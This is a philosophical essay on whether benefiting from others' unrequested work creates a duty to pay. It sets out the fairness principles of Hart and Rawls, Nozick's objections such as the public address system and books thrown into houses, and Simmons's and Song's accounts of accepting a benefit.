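# Does benefiting from others' work create a duty to pay for it?

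## What an unrequested benefit is, and what a duty to pay would be

A farmer whose field floods every winter digs a drain along its lower edge. The drain also dries out her neighbour's field, and he harvests a better crop the following summer. He never asked for the drain, and she never mentioned it to him. Philosophers, lawyers and economists disagree about whether he owes her anything, partly because they use the same few words to mean different things.

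The neighbour has received an *unrequested benefit*, a gain from another's effort that the recipient neither asked for nor agreed to pay for. Economists would call his better crop a *positive externality*, or spillover, meaning a benefit of an activity that goes to people who are not party to it and do not pay for it. The stock example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry, is the honey producer whose bees pollinate the orchard next door. The two terms overlap but don't always apply to the same cases. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, imagines a stranger who slips into his yard and mows the lawn while he is out of town. The mowing is an unrequested benefit, but hardly a side effect of some other activity.

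A good is *excludable* if its producer can withhold it from a particular person at reasonable cost. The farmer cannot dry her own land and leave his wet without sinking a wall between the fields, so the drainage is nonexcludable as far as he is concerned. A good is *nonrival* if one person can use it without leaving less for others. The drainage is nonrival too, since her land stays just as dry when his is drained. A *public good* is both nonexcludable and nonrival, at least to a large degree; street lighting and national defence are the usual examples. Some goods have only one of the two properties. It is hard to keep boats away from fish in the open sea, but a fish that one boat lands is gone for the rest. A cinema can turn people away, even though one more viewer in a half-empty house takes nothing from the others. Whether a good is excludable also depends on technology and law. Radio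 broadcasts once reached anybody with a receiver, but digital technology now lets broadcasters shut listeners out, and anyone can use an idea until somebody patents it.

In *The Free Rider Problem*, Cullity distinguishes nonexcludability from what he calls compulsoriness, the recipient's inability to avoid the good without excessive cost. A published theorem is nonexcludable because it is hard to keep from anyone, but it isn't compulsory because people can leave it unread. The benefit to the neighbour's water table is compulsory because he has no such choice.

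A *free rider* is someone who enjoys a good that others pay or work to produce and does not contribute. This definition leaves open whether the free rider does anything wrong, although the term sounds like an accusation. If the good is nonrival, it is hard to see why free riding would be wrong, because his enjoying the good makes nobody worse off. Cullity reports the common answer, that the wrong is unfairness rather than harm, because the free rider takes a privilege that he relies on others not taking.

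In his *Treatise* of 1739–40, David Hume described the underlying difficulty with the example of draining a meadow. Two neighbours who own the meadow in common can easily agree to drain it, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand owners will find it nearly impossible, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. The farmer had only one neighbour to deal with and could have talked to him before she started digging. Much of the argument among philosophers is about how far failing to do so counts against her.

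### Five questions about the drain

"Does he owe her for the drain?" combines at least five questions: whether he owes anything, to whom, how much, whether in money or in kind, and whether anyone may make him pay. A person can answer yes to the first and still think that the farmer has no right to bill him.

If the farmer dug the ditch alone, any payment the neighbour owes is obviously owed to her. If twenty landowners dug a network of ditches, the neighbour might owe each of them, or their association, or only those who have kept their own stretch clear. H. L. A. Hart, the legal philosopher whose 1955 essay began the modern debate, thought it mattered a good deal whether a duty is owed to a particular person. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate his point with the Ten Commandments, which impose duties but leave no room for rights. On Hart's account, a right gives its holder control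 over the duty. If the farmer has a right to payment, she can insist on it or let the neighbour off, which a bystander who merely thinks the neighbour ought to pay cannot do.

Suppose that the drain cost £900 and is worth £1,500 to her and £300 to him. He might owe £300, which is all that he gained, or £150, which is a share of the cost in proportion to his share of the gain. If the measure is what it cost her to include him, he owes nothing, because she would have dug the same drain had his field not been there. Simmons favours proportion for cooperative schemes, so that those who stand to gain most bear most of the burden. Outside such schemes he finds no formula, and he quotes Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, on a poor man who pulls a rich one out of the water. Nobody thinks the rich man must hand over all he would have given for his life, but half a crown would be stingy,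 even if it more than repaid the effort. Something in between seems right to Sidgwick, who admits that he can find no clear principle for setting the amount.

People can pay in work instead of money. The neighbour could spend a day each autumn clearing silt from the drain, and in some arrangements the others plainly expect work. Simmons describes a softball team of nine friends that raises money by collecting and selling old newspapers. When one of them plays but never collects, the complaint is that he has not done his part.

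An *enforceable duty* is one that others may use force or law to make someone perform. Cullity treats the claim that a duty is enforceable as stronger than the claim that it exists. Even if the neighbour is behaving unreasonably, it does not follow that the others may coerce him, and perhaps they should just get on with the work and think less of him. Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, holds instead that any moral obligation is in principle fit for enforcement, as long as the penalty is proportionate to the stakes and the offender's fault, and private people leave most of the enforcing to a functioning state. Ordinary practice gives Cullity some support, since someone who breaks a promise to come to dinner has failed in a duty, but hardly anyone would use the law to enforce it. Arneson can answer that legal enforcement would be disproportionate. On either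 view, anyone who wants to compel payment must show more than that the recipient ought to pay.

### Debts, gratitude and subsidies

A strong feeling that the neighbour ought to do *something* may be about gratitude rather than debt. A debt has a creditor who may claim it, and it is definite enough for the debtor to know when he has paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* entry describes gratitude as the proper response to a benefactor's beneficence, made up of beliefs, feelings, thanks and a readiness to do the benefactor a good turn, with wide latitude about what to do and when. Some writers think it is a mistake to make a return too soon or match the gift too closely, because the giver may take the return for payment and so for a refusal of the gift. A benefactor who demands a return makes the original kindness look more like a loan.

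The philosopher Christopher Wellman concludes that gratitude is not a duty. He reasons that third parties may often step in when someone fails in a duty, and the law may often enforce one, but neither should intervene when a friend is ungrateful (McConnell 2023). On this view, the benefactor deserves gratitude but has no right to it. *What Kind of a Debt Is a Debt of Gratitude?* begins from a puzzle about denying this right. Most philosophers think the beneficiary owes gratitude *to* the benefactor, yet deny that the benefactor has any claim to it, so it is hard to see what "to" means here.

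Simmons believes that people can have real obligations of gratitude, but only if five conditions are met. The benefactor must have made some special effort or sacrifice. She must have given the benefit intentionally, voluntarily and not for reasons of self-interest. She must not have forced it on the recipient without justification. The recipient must want the benefit, and he must not object to receiving it from her in particular (Simmons allows for what he would want if he were, for example, conscious or sober). The farmer dug her drain for her own crop, so by these conditions her neighbour owes her no gratitude, however pleased he is. Similarly, a victim owes no gratitude to a man who scares off a mugger just by happening to appear in the alley.

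One of Simmons's own examples of a duty of gratitude fits the category awkwardly. A medical student finds an accident victim and drives him to hospital in a new Porsche at sixty miles an hour over back roads, damaging the suspension. Simmons thinks that the victim must pay for the repair if he can afford it, and that only gratitude explains why. But the repair bill is a definite sum that the student could decently send to the victim, so the duty to pay it looks much more like a debt than a duty of gratitude.

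A policy reason to subsidise useful work is also distinct from a duty to pay for it. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that the state should build lighthouses out of a compulsory levy, because no one can make passing ships pay a toll and so no one would build a lighthouse for profit. Since the levy's purpose is to get the lighthouse built, the argument would hold even if no captain owed the keeper anything, and the levy might fall on people who never go to sea. The farmer's drain is already in the ground, so there is a policy reason to pay her only if the payment would encourage other people to dig other drains. Any debt the neighbour owes her does not depend on that encouragement.

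### Hart's principle and Rawls's

The best-known attempt to derive a debt from an unrequested benefit is the *principle of fairness*, or fair play, which holds that those who benefit from a fair cooperative scheme owe its participants a share of the burden. Arneson illustrates it with a farming village threatened by bandits. Some of the farmers organise a defence in which they take turns as sentries, and when a sentry raises the alarm, everyone takes up arms. If almost all the farmers join, each is much more likely to keep his life and property, and above a certain level of participation each new recruit makes all of them safer. Now suppose that one farmer never stands watch.

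According to Hart's principle, when several people run a joint undertaking under rules and so limit their own freedom, those who have kept the rules may claim "a similar submission" from anyone who has benefited from their doing so. The sleeping farmer has benefited, so he must take his turn. He owes a night on the hillside to the villagers who have stood watch, even if the rules put an official in charge of the rota.

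John Rawls took up the idea in 1964 and restated it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the later version, a person must do his part under the rules of an institution if the institution is just and if he has "voluntarily accepted the benefits of the arrangement" or used the opportunities it offers to further his own interests. This adds conditions of justice and voluntary acceptance, and the second changes the verdict on the village. *Receipt* is merely getting a benefit, while *acceptance* is taking it willingly, knowing that others bear the burden of providing it. In a second version of Simmons's lawn-mowing example, the stranger first asks whether the owner would like the lawn mowed, and the owner says yes. Only in this version has the owner accepted the benefit. The sleeping farmer has received protection, but it is much less clear that he has accepted it, since the sentries guard the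 whole valley and he could escape their help only by moving out. If he thinks the bandits are a rumour and would rather take his chances, he has no duty to the others under Rawls's principle, though he still has one under Hart's.

That contrast rests on Hart's wording, and Simmons is unsure that the wording captures what Hart meant. Elsewhere in the essay, Hart says that all special rights, which arise from dealings between particular people, come from earlier voluntary actions, so he may have assumed that the beneficiary had joined the scheme or accepted its benefits. Arneson's formula, which he calls the Hart-Rawls principle, combines the two views. The scheme must be just, as in Rawls, but a person need only have benefited from it, as in Hart.

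Rawls's 1964 version also required that the scheme yield its advantages only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates. Simmons thinks this condition is unnecessary. He imagines a community that bans evening lawn-watering to maintain water pressure, even though it would be enough for half the households to comply. He thinks a household that secretly waters its lawn in the evening still treats the others unfairly. Arneson disagrees, because he thinks it is not unfair to enjoy the benefit without complying if one more person's compliance would help nobody. The farmer's drain does not raise this problem, because the farmer would be better off if the neighbour paid her £150.

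### From political obligation to everything else

Hart and Rawls wanted to explain political obligation, the supposed duty to obey the law because it is the law. The traditional account rested on consent, which is about as clear a source of obligation as there is, but few people have ever given it. Simmons argues that neither voting nor staying in the country amounts to consent as things stand. He cites Hume's comparison with a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who does not agree to the captain's rule by not jumping into the ocean. Basing the obligation on benefits seemed to avoid this problem, because nearly everybody gets something from courts, police and defence. On this account, citizens would owe obedience to one another, because each had put up with the law's restraints, rather than to a government with which they had made a bargain.

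Rawls gave up this use of the principle in 1971. As Cullity explains, the benefits of a state are compulsory, and the state claims a right to force people to pay for them. Both facts are hard to reconcile with a principle that depends on voluntary acceptance. Other philosophers continued Hart's project by dropping the requirement of acceptance, so a dispute about obeying the law became one about unrequested benefits in general.

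Neither principle is specific to states. Simmons applies fair play to tenants who organise to improve their building, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's list of public goods includes scientific ideas and public health, where each person who avoids an infection lowers the risk to everyone else. The drain fits less well, because a woman who digs on her own land for her own crop hasn't set up a joint scheme or restrained herself under any rules. If her neighbour owes her anything, either the principle of fairness must extend to people who produce benefits alone, or the debt must have some other source.

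Robert Nozick, replying to Hart in 1974, held that nobody can put others in debt by giving them a benefit without their prior agreement, whether by throwing books into their houses or by entertaining their neighbourhood over loudspeakers. Simmons, building on Rawls, holds that the duty of fair play arises when a participant accepts a scheme's benefits. Arneson, George Klosko and Cullity think fairness can require payment even without acceptance, but they differ on the conditions. Klosko considers whether everyone can be presumed to want the good, while Cullity has tried to explain what makes refusing to pay for unsolicited benefits unfair. Courts handle such claims under the law of *restitution*, which requires people to return or pay for gains they are not entitled to keep for free. It covers some unrequested benefits but not others. Economists mostly treat payment as a way to get more of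 the useful activity, whether or not anyone owes it.

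## Nozick's view: no debt without prior agreement

The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick is the best-known critic of the idea that a benefit alone creates a debt. Taylor (2021), in *Political Obligations and Public Goods*, singles out his objections as the most notable that the principle of fairness has faced. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, starts from the premise that individuals have rights and asks what kind of state could arise without anyone violating them. He holds that a group has no rights beyond those its members bring to it. If one villager may not march the sleeping farmer up the hillside to stand watch, neither may a hundred. The principle of fairness looks like a counterexample, because it gives people who start a scheme a claim on somebody who never joined. A government could use the principle to coerce people who had never consented to be governed.

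Nozick sees why such a principle would be useful. Unanimous agreement is very hard to get, for the reason Hume gave about his thousand meadow owners, and a right to compel free riders would solve that problem. But this right requires both that the free rider owes the others his cooperation and that they may force him to give what he owes. Nozick rejects both premises, starting with the second.

### Owing and forcing

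Hart thought that anyone who is owed a debt has a right to use force to collect it. If the neighbour promises the farmer a day's work clearing silt, the farmer gains, on this view, a right to the work and a right to make him do it. Hart reasoned that such promises would have no point if people were free to force one another anyway, so everyone must have a natural right not to be forced.

Nozick finds this argument puzzling. Suppose the neighbour has promised nothing but tells the farmer she may force him to clear the silt. This permits her to force him, but he still doesn't owe her the work. Owing must therefore include something besides being open to force, and Nozick suggests that owing could consist of this other element alone. The debtor would do wrong if he failed to perform, and the creditor could release him, but the debt alone wouldn't entitle her to force him.

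In another of his examples, a cautious man makes a promise only after the other person has promised not to force him to keep it. His promise binds him, but it would be implausible to say that it gives the other person a right to force him. A promise not to murder someone also creates an obligation to the person who receives the promise, but it gives that person no new right to prevent the murder, because they already had one. Nozick then argues that if, as Hart reasons, special rights have a point only where people may not otherwise use force, general rights, which everybody holds against everybody, would seem to have a point only where people may otherwise use it.

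The murder example proves little, since a person can have two grounds for the same right. The cautious promise is better evidence, because it is a real obligation that the other party has no right to enforce. Arneson, who thinks any moral obligation is in principle fit for enforcement, could reply that the other party would have had that right but gave it up in advance. So the examples show that a right to use force doesn't follow from a debt alone, though it might still accompany most debts. Nozick needs only the first point, because anyone who wants to conscript the sleeping farmer now has to explain why others may enforce a duty of fair play in particular.

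### The public address system

To test the duty itself, Nozick imagines a man who lives in a neighbourhood with 364 other adults. Some of them find a public address system and decide to provide entertainment. They post a list that assigns each adult one day to play records, read news bulletins and tell amusing stories. People can easily swap days. For 138 days everyone does his part, and the man sometimes opens his window to listen, enjoys some music or chuckles at a story. Nozick thinks that, as things stand, the man surely has no obligation to take his turn when his own day arrives.

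The reason is that the man would rather keep his day and have no broadcasts than give up the day for a year of them, and he may have known this all along. The usual free rider wants the scheme to exist and would contribute his share if that were the only way to get it, but this man would refuse the bargain if offered it. Nozick cannot see how the others could bind him to it simply by going ahead.

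The man could at least have kept his window shut, but residents have no such choice in Nozick's next example. Each day a different resident sweeps the entire street, and nobody can walk down it without enjoying the result. Nozick asks whether a man who doesn't much care about clean streets must take his turn sweeping, or else imagine dirt as he walks so as not to benefit as a free rider. He also asks whether the man must mow his front lawn as often as his neighbours mow theirs. One could object that these goods are trivial, but Nozick is arguing against a principle that, as he states it, makes no exception for trivial goods.

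Nozick then tries to repair the principle. At the very least, he says, a person must gain more from the others' work than he loses by doing his share. This condition is strict, because what the man loses by giving up a day includes whatever else he could have done with it. He may enjoy the broadcasts very much and still prefer a day's hiking to a year of them, in which case the condition fails. He meets it only if there is nothing he could do with the day, even by rearranging his other activities, that he would prefer to the year's entertainment. The farmer's neighbour does meet it if the drain is worth £300 to him and his share is £150, since he would rather have the drain than anything else £150 could buy.

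Nozick objects to the principle even with this condition. Suppose that giving up a day costs each resident £100, and that a year of broadcasts is worth £105 to one man and £1,000 to each of the others. He gains £5 and they each gain £900, yet everyone is asked to give a day. This is a good objection to equal shares, but it doesn't show that he owes nothing. If burdens should be proportional to benefits, as Simmons thinks, the organisers could ask him for an hour instead of a day.

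Changing the size of the share won't help with the last difficulty. The neighbours are reading philosophy on the radio, and the man would like them to read the Talmud. Given that choice, the readings are worth what he would give up to take part. But he wants to draw attention to his own proposal, which he thinks they have ignored, and joining in would make their programme harder to change. A defender of the principle of fairness could tell him to take his turn and argue for the Talmud in the meantime, though he would then lose whatever leverage his refusal gives him. Nozick intends the man's complaint to count even against a just scheme. He says in a note that he deliberately avoided a scheme in which the man had no fair say, because Rawls would object that such a scheme was unjust and so created no duties.

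Defenders of the principle have answered objections like these by adding conditions, but Taylor points out that the principle then covers fewer of the public goods that governments supply. Nozick allows that some modified version might escape his objections, but he is certain that it would be too complicated to combine with a principle that allowed people to enforce it in a state of nature, where there is no government. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick's book, finds little argument for this claim. Nozick lets people enforce his own principle of compensation, under which those who forbid a risky activity must make up for the disadvantage they cause. If the worry is that people would disagree about what a complicated principle required, they would also disagree about what this one required.

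### Books through the window

In Nozick's most quoted example, which is simpler than the public address system, somebody gives a man a book and then grabs money from him to pay for it. Nozick says that the giver may not do this, even if the man has nothing better to spend the money on. Under this proviso, the book is worth its price and the man has no better use for the money, so the objection about hiking does not apply and only his agreement is missing.

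Nozick then varies the example to weaken the giver's claim. In one version, throwing books into people's houses is the giver's best way of getting exercise. He gains from it himself, so he can no longer present it as a sacrifice for the readers' sake. In another, the books are thrust into people's houses as an unavoidable side effect of something else he is doing. He then has no intention to benefit the readers, much like the farmer who dug a drain for her own crop and couldn't stop it from drying the field next door.

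Nozick's next variation matters most for spillovers. He supposes that the thrower cannot collect any money for the books, which makes it inadvisable or too expensive for him to carry on. The readers might now lose by not paying, because the books will stop coming. Nozick says this does not change his conclusion. As with Mill's lighthouse, the readers may have a reason to pay for more books, but they do not owe anything for the ones they already have.

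Nozick argues that if nobody may charge for benefits that were expensive to provide, then certainly nobody may charge for costless ones, since there is no expense to share. The neighbour's benefit from the drain was costless if one counts only the extra cost of including his field, which was nothing, but not if one counts the whole £900. The weakest claimant is someone who demands payment for costless benefits that other people provided, because he has no expense to recover and did none of the work.

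Nozick thinks that a society is in this position when it claims payment for what its members have inherited. Everyone benefits from language, institutions and ways of doing things that a long string of forgotten people created. He accepts that people are partly "social products" in this sense, but he denies that they therefore owe a "general floating debt" that current society may collect and spend as it likes. The people who did the work are dead and cannot collect, so any payment would go to people who did not do it.

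The Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society* overstates the passage's reach by crediting it with demolishing a principal justification for the welfare state. The passage answers the argument that a shared inheritance gives present society an open-ended claim, but it has no bearing on the argument that welfare payments are justified because the recipients need them. A hospital that living people staff and pay for is also not a costless gift from the dead, so Nozick has to rely on his earlier variations to show that its beneficiaries owe nothing.

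Most of those variations depend on the original example. If the first giver may not charge, neither may the givers with weaker claims. But it isn't obvious that the first giver has the strongest possible claim, partly because he could have asked the recipient before giving. Rabinowitz describes a passer-by who finds a man unconscious in the street and hires an ambulance, and the doctors save the man's life. Rabinowitz thinks it plausible that the passer-by may make the man repay the fare, although the man never agreed to it. Nozick doesn't discuss such cases, and Rabinowitz argues that Nozick's basic ideas don't settle them. Nozick holds that no person is a resource for others, but a rescuer who asks only for his costs is hardly treating the patient as a resource.

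The book-giver also differs from the villagers who keep watch for bandits. He has no scheme or rules, so unlike them he cannot complain that somebody is taking advantage of his restraint. Nozick says that a group, like an individual, may not give people benefits and then demand payment. This follows if groups can have no rights that their members lack, but the principle of fairness was supposed to be a counterexample to that claim, so someone who already accepts that principle will find the comparison with the book-giver unconvincing.

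### What the grabbing proves

Nozick uses the example of the book to object to *enforcing* the principle of fairness, and in it the giver grabs money from the man who received the book. People may dislike the grabbing whether or not they think the man owes anything. If he had borrowed ten pounds from a colleague, he would owe it, but many people would still object if the colleague took it out of his wallet.

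Nozick has a partial answer. People in a state of nature have no courts and may enforce their own rights, so a lender there could collect what he had lent. If the book-giver may not collect, his position must differ from the lender's. But the difference might only be that the man's debt to him is unenforceable. Nozick has already argued that people can have obligations that others have no right to enforce, so he cannot conclude that nobody ought to pay for the book just because nobody may seize the money.

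Some of Nozick's wording goes further. He says the giver may not *demand* payment, and that people "need not repay" one person for costless benefits that someone else provided. A giver who may not demand payment has no right to it in Hart's sense. The man might still do wrong by offering nothing to a giver who is badly out of pocket. But if nobody may claim or waive the payment, and nobody has fixed the amount, this duty is hard to distinguish from gratitude.

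The public address system is better evidence against the duty itself, because nobody in that story uses force. The neighbours post a list, and Nozick asks whether the man is obligated to take his turn. But the example shows only that he need not take part in a scheme that isn't worth a day to him. It doesn't show that the farmer's neighbour, who gains twice what his share would cost, owes nothing. Nozick says in a note that Rawls's argument for the principle of fairness supports only the narrower principle that people must keep genuine promises. If he is right, the principle of fairness lacks support, though that doesn't prove it false.

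The Mises Institute takes Nozick to hold that people who benefit from others' activities have no obligation to pay. He probably did believe this, but the book supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody may force them to pay. His later work also distinguishes between what people ought to do and what they may be forced to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he wrote in 2001 that ethics has several layers and that a society may compel people to observe only the first, a set of rights against interference. A duty to pay for unrequested benefits could belong to another layer, in which case others might criticise people who failed to pay but may not force them to.

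### Who pays for the minimal state?

Rabinowitz argues that Nozick himself needs an enforceable principle of fairness. In Nozick's account of how a state could arise, people in a state of nature buy protection from private agencies, and one agency comes to dominate the territory. A few independents prefer to punish wrongdoers themselves, sometimes by unreliable methods. The agency may stop them from using those methods on its clients, but under the principle of compensation it must make up for any disadvantage this causes them. The cheapest way is usually to protect them against its own clients, at a reduced price if necessary. The agency then controls the use of force and protects everyone in the territory, and Nozick counts it as a minimal state.

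If the agency may collect the compensation from everyone who is safer as a result, whether or not they agreed, it is charging people for a benefit they didn't request. Rabinowitz concedes that the case of the independents doesn't raise this problem. As Nozick explains, the agency can sell two policies, only one of which covers clients against risky private punishment. Clients who want that cover pay extra, and the extra money compensates the independents. The benefit is excludable, so nobody receives it without buying it.

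Car insurance is a harder case. Nozick considers forbidding people to drive without liability insurance, and notes with surprise that his principle might then oblige others to fund insurance for drivers too poor to buy it. Rabinowitz points out that the prohibition would protect everyone who shares the roads with those drivers, whether or not they had contributed. Suppose the compensation comes to £100,000 and 1,000 people benefit, so an equal share is £100. Each of them might prefer paying £100 to having no prohibition, but still refuse in the hope that the others will pay a little more. If too little money comes in, the agency must drop the prohibition or collect by force. To justify force, it needs some enforceable version of the principle of fairness.

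Rabinowitz sketches such a principle, which would apply only where people cooperate under rules that make everyone's rights more secure, and where it would be very costly to get each person's consent or impossible to leave anyone out. A scheme to limit dangerous driving or pollution could qualify. The principle could not justify charging people for books thrown into their houses, so a person can accept it and still agree with Nozick about that case. Rabinowitz admits that it conflicts with Nozick's ban on using force against people who haven't violated anyone's rights, since it would bind even those who offered to cover the cost of being left out.

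The best reply is that Nozick's state doesn't force anyone to pay. The philosopher Eric Mack, writing for the book's fiftieth anniversary, stresses that the state sells its services to customers and levies no taxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people are free not to subscribe and to hope they benefit from a general reduction in crime. Nozick expects few to do so, partly because the state protects the nonsubscribers it compensates only against its own paying clients, so a subscription becomes more valuable as more people go without one.

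This reply makes Nozick consistent, but it means some worthwhile protection may never be provided. If too few road users contribute, his state must let uninsured drivers keep driving, even though every road user would rather pay £100 than face them. Mack also notes that while nobody has to buy protection from this state, it largely prevents people from buying it elsewhere.

Nozick's own discussion of risk suggests another way out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats some rights there as claims to compensation, which others may override without consent if they leave the right-holder no worse off and asking first isn't feasible. If people's rights over their money are like this, a state could tax them and give them protection worth at least as much in return. It could never get everyone's agreement first, because each person would hope to benefit without paying.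 Mack himself, in *Nozickian arguments for the more-than-minimal state* (2011), concludes that Nozick's best answer to the anarchist supports a state that provides only protection but is more than minimal in how it funds that protection. Wendt (2016), in *Political Authority and the Minimal State*, also argues that a minimal state could tax people without violating their rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, instead holds that Nozick relies on a restricted conception of rights and that his justification of the state fails at every step.

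On the compensation view, the book-giver still may not take the money, because he could have asked first. But the villagers might be able to charge the sleeping farmer for their protection if it is worth more to him than the charge. Later in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, however, Nozick describes ownership as the right to decide what happens to a thing, and he objects to taking the fruits of people's labour without their consent. On that stricter view, the farmer may keep his money no matter how much safer the villagers' protection has made him.

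## The view that accepting a benefit creates the duty

In most of Nozick's examples, other people thrust a benefit on someone who did little or nothing to get it. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, agrees that such a person owes nothing. He says it would be outrageous to require everyone who gained from a scheme to do their part in it. But he thinks Hart and Rawls had a narrower principle in mind, and that Nozick completely overlooks the difference between receiving a benefit and accepting one.

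In one of Simmons's examples, a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with an experimental drug that makes him much stronger and more intelligent. The man has benefited, but it would be an abuse of language to say that he accepted the benefit, so even an enormous gain needn't involve acceptance. The kidnapping may partly explain our reaction to this case, but nobody behaves badly in another of Simmons's examples. A woman joins a scheme that greatly increases her income, and she starts sending her friends expensive presents. The friends are better off because of the scheme, and may be delighted with the presents, but it would be absurd to tell them to do their part in the scheme, because they have had no dealings with it.

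### Jones and the well

If only participants owe anything, a follower of Nozick can ask how a person becomes a participant. If people become participants by agreeing to do their part, their duty comes from that agreement, and the principle of fairness is not a separate source of duty.

Simmons answers with the example of a neighbourhood where the tap water has turned yellow and tastes unpleasant. The residents vote at a meeting to dig a public well, which they will pay for and maintain. Jones angrily announces that nothing could make him consent to such a ridiculous enterprise, and the others dig the well without him. He soon envies them their clean water, so every night he takes some home from the well, knowing that nobody will miss it.

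Jones explicitly refused to consent, so an agreement can't explain why he owes a share of the cost. Harm can't explain it either, because the water he takes leaves no one short. Simmons thinks Jones owes a share because he went out of his way to take what the others had worked to provide.

A follower of Nozick might reply that the others own the well and Jones is simply stealing from it. *Fairness, Benefits, and Voluntary Acceptance* (Song 2023) opens with an example where that reply is harder to make. Some parents run a daycare cooperative in a public park, and ten of them are on duty each day. One mother drops her children off every morning but never takes a shift, although her job would let her. With so many adults there, nobody notices, and the extra work for each of them is negligible. She takes no one's property, but she still seems to treat the other parents unfairly.

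Simmons thinks it stretches the idea of consent too far to say that she tacitly agreed to the rules by leaving her children there. Consent is a response to a clear choice, but most people in cooperative schemes just go along with them, taking the benefits and carrying the burdens. Their behaviour leads others to expect them to continue, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to do so. Consent also requires a person to realise that he is committing himself to something, whereas he can accept a benefit without knowing that acceptance creates a duty.

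Acceptance also serves some of the purposes of Rawls's requirement that a scheme be just. Simmons drops that requirement, and thinks fair play has some force even among members of a criminal conspiracy. In his view, those whom a scheme treats unfairly owe only a small share, in proportion to the benefits it allots them, and they can avoid owing even that by refusing the benefits. Refusing is easy when the benefit is water from a well, but much harder when it is clean air.

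### Accepting a good that reaches everyone

Simmons calls a benefit "readily available" if people can easily avoid it, and "open" if they can't avoid it without considerable inconvenience. Police patrols are an open benefit, because people can escape their protection only by leaving the area. But a householder who is going away can ask the police to watch his house, and that service is readily available. People generally have to make some effort to get a readily available benefit, so it is usually clear that they have accepted it.

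On this account, a person accepts a benefit either by trying to get it and succeeding or by taking it "willingly and knowingly". A resident can hardly try to get patrols that already pass his door, so people normally accept open benefits in the second way, which depends on what they think. To take the patrols willingly, he must not believe that they are forced on him or that they aren't worth the price he must pay. To take them knowingly, he must understand that a cooperative scheme provides them.

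Simmons tests these conditions on a scheme to beautify a neighbourhood, in which tenants must help to look after community land at weekends. Two tenants refuse. Oscar hates neat gardens, so he gets no benefit. Willie likes a tidy neighbourhood as much as anyone, but would rather live somewhere ugly than give up his spare time. He does benefit, but he has not accepted the benefit, because he doesn't think it is worth the work.

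Simmons admits that many people would call Willie a free rider. To show that they are wrong, he introduces Sam, a salesman who works in the neighbourhood eight hours a day and enjoys its beauty about as much as Willie does. The residents love Sam and might make him an honorary member of the community, but it would be laughable to demand that he spend his weekends weeding. Willie has done no more than Sam to join the scheme, so Simmons concludes that Willie owes no more than Sam does.

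The comparison is persuasive if Willie wouldn't give up any time for a tidy neighbourhood. But he may object only to the share the council set. If he would happily give one Saturday a year, it seems odd that he owes nothing just because the council asked for too much. Since Simmons favours proportional shares, he could say that Willie would owe the Saturday if the council asked for that instead.

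### Whether citizens accept what the state provides

The rule of law, defence, pollution control and most other benefits of the state are open, so citizens accept them only if they take them willingly and knowingly. Simmons thinks few citizens do. Many barely notice the benefits. Others face high taxes, military service or laws against private pleasures, and conclude that the benefits are not worth these burdens. They may be mistaken, but they haven't taken the benefits willingly. Many people also think of themselves as buying services from a central authority with their taxes, not as sharing in the work of their fellow citizens, so they don't take the benefits knowingly. Simmons concludes that fair play can explain the political obligations of very few citizens in very few states, and more likely of none. According to Cullity, the lack of voluntary acceptance has become the standard objection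 to basing political obligation on fairness.

*Fairness and political obligation* (2004) argues that Simmons's criteria for accepting a benefit are too restrictive. Song (2012), in *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, largely keeps the criteria and argues that most citizens meet them. In an American pilot survey, more than 95% of respondents agreed that their form of government was still the best for them. In General Social Survey data from 1972 to 2006, 95.1% thought jury service very or somewhat important, and 91.4% rated the importance of paying taxes at five or more out of seven. Song doubts that people could be proud of a system and think it important to do their part in it while rejecting the goods it provides.

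The surveys are good evidence that most citizens don't resent the state. They are weaker evidence that citizens accept its benefits, because none of the questions was about whether people would take those benefits at the price they pay for them. Someone might think it important to pay taxes because they believe in obeying the law, or because they want the poor to have the money. Song concedes that support and acceptance are different, but he thinks that in practice people rarely have one without the other. He also grants that the 5% or so who don't support the system have no obligation of fairness to it, although they use the same roads and courts as everyone else.

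### Why wanting the benefit might matter

Cullity thinks that free riders act unfairly because they give themselves objectionably preferential treatment, and he doubts that it matters whether they take a benefit or merely receive it. Song replies that a person who merely receives a benefit isn't intentionally making an exception of himself. A person intentionally makes an exception of himself when he wants the benefit, knows that others bear a burden to produce it, and leaves that burden to them.

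Cullity's main counterexample is a fisherman who goes on polluting a lake after all the others have agreed to stop and to pay for its upkeep. The fisherman says he never chose the benefits of a cleaner lake, yet his refusal seems unfair. Song suspects it seems unfair only because he gives no reason for not wanting clean water and so sounds insincere. In Song's version, algae have poisoned a village's only lake. The one filter that works is a membrane from cows' stomachs, and the villagers spend a day each month butchering cattle to supply it. One villager is a vegetarian who thinks butchering cattle is as bad as murder. She would rather drink the polluted water, but she can't, because the filter cleans the whole lake. Her refusal to help doesn't seem unfair. Cullity makes an exception for people who raise a legitimate moral objection to a scheme, so Song adds that the verdict would be the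 same if she merely found the slaughter revolting.

Those who think acceptance is unnecessary can say that the vegetarian is excused because the scheme burdens her more than it benefits her. Song asks how anyone could know this without considering what she wants, since there seems to be no objective way to weigh her health against her revulsion. He concludes that benefiting from a scheme partly means wanting its product even given the burdens of taking part. If so, even people who claim that receiving a benefit is enough to create the duty are tacitly relying on acceptance.

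This argument supports only half of Simmons's account. Another villager might never have heard of the filter but would gladly do a day's butchering a month in return for clean water. The scheme gives her clean water on terms she would accept, so by Song's reasoning about preferences she benefits from it. But she hasn't taken the benefit knowingly, and there is no reason in the argument why that should matter.

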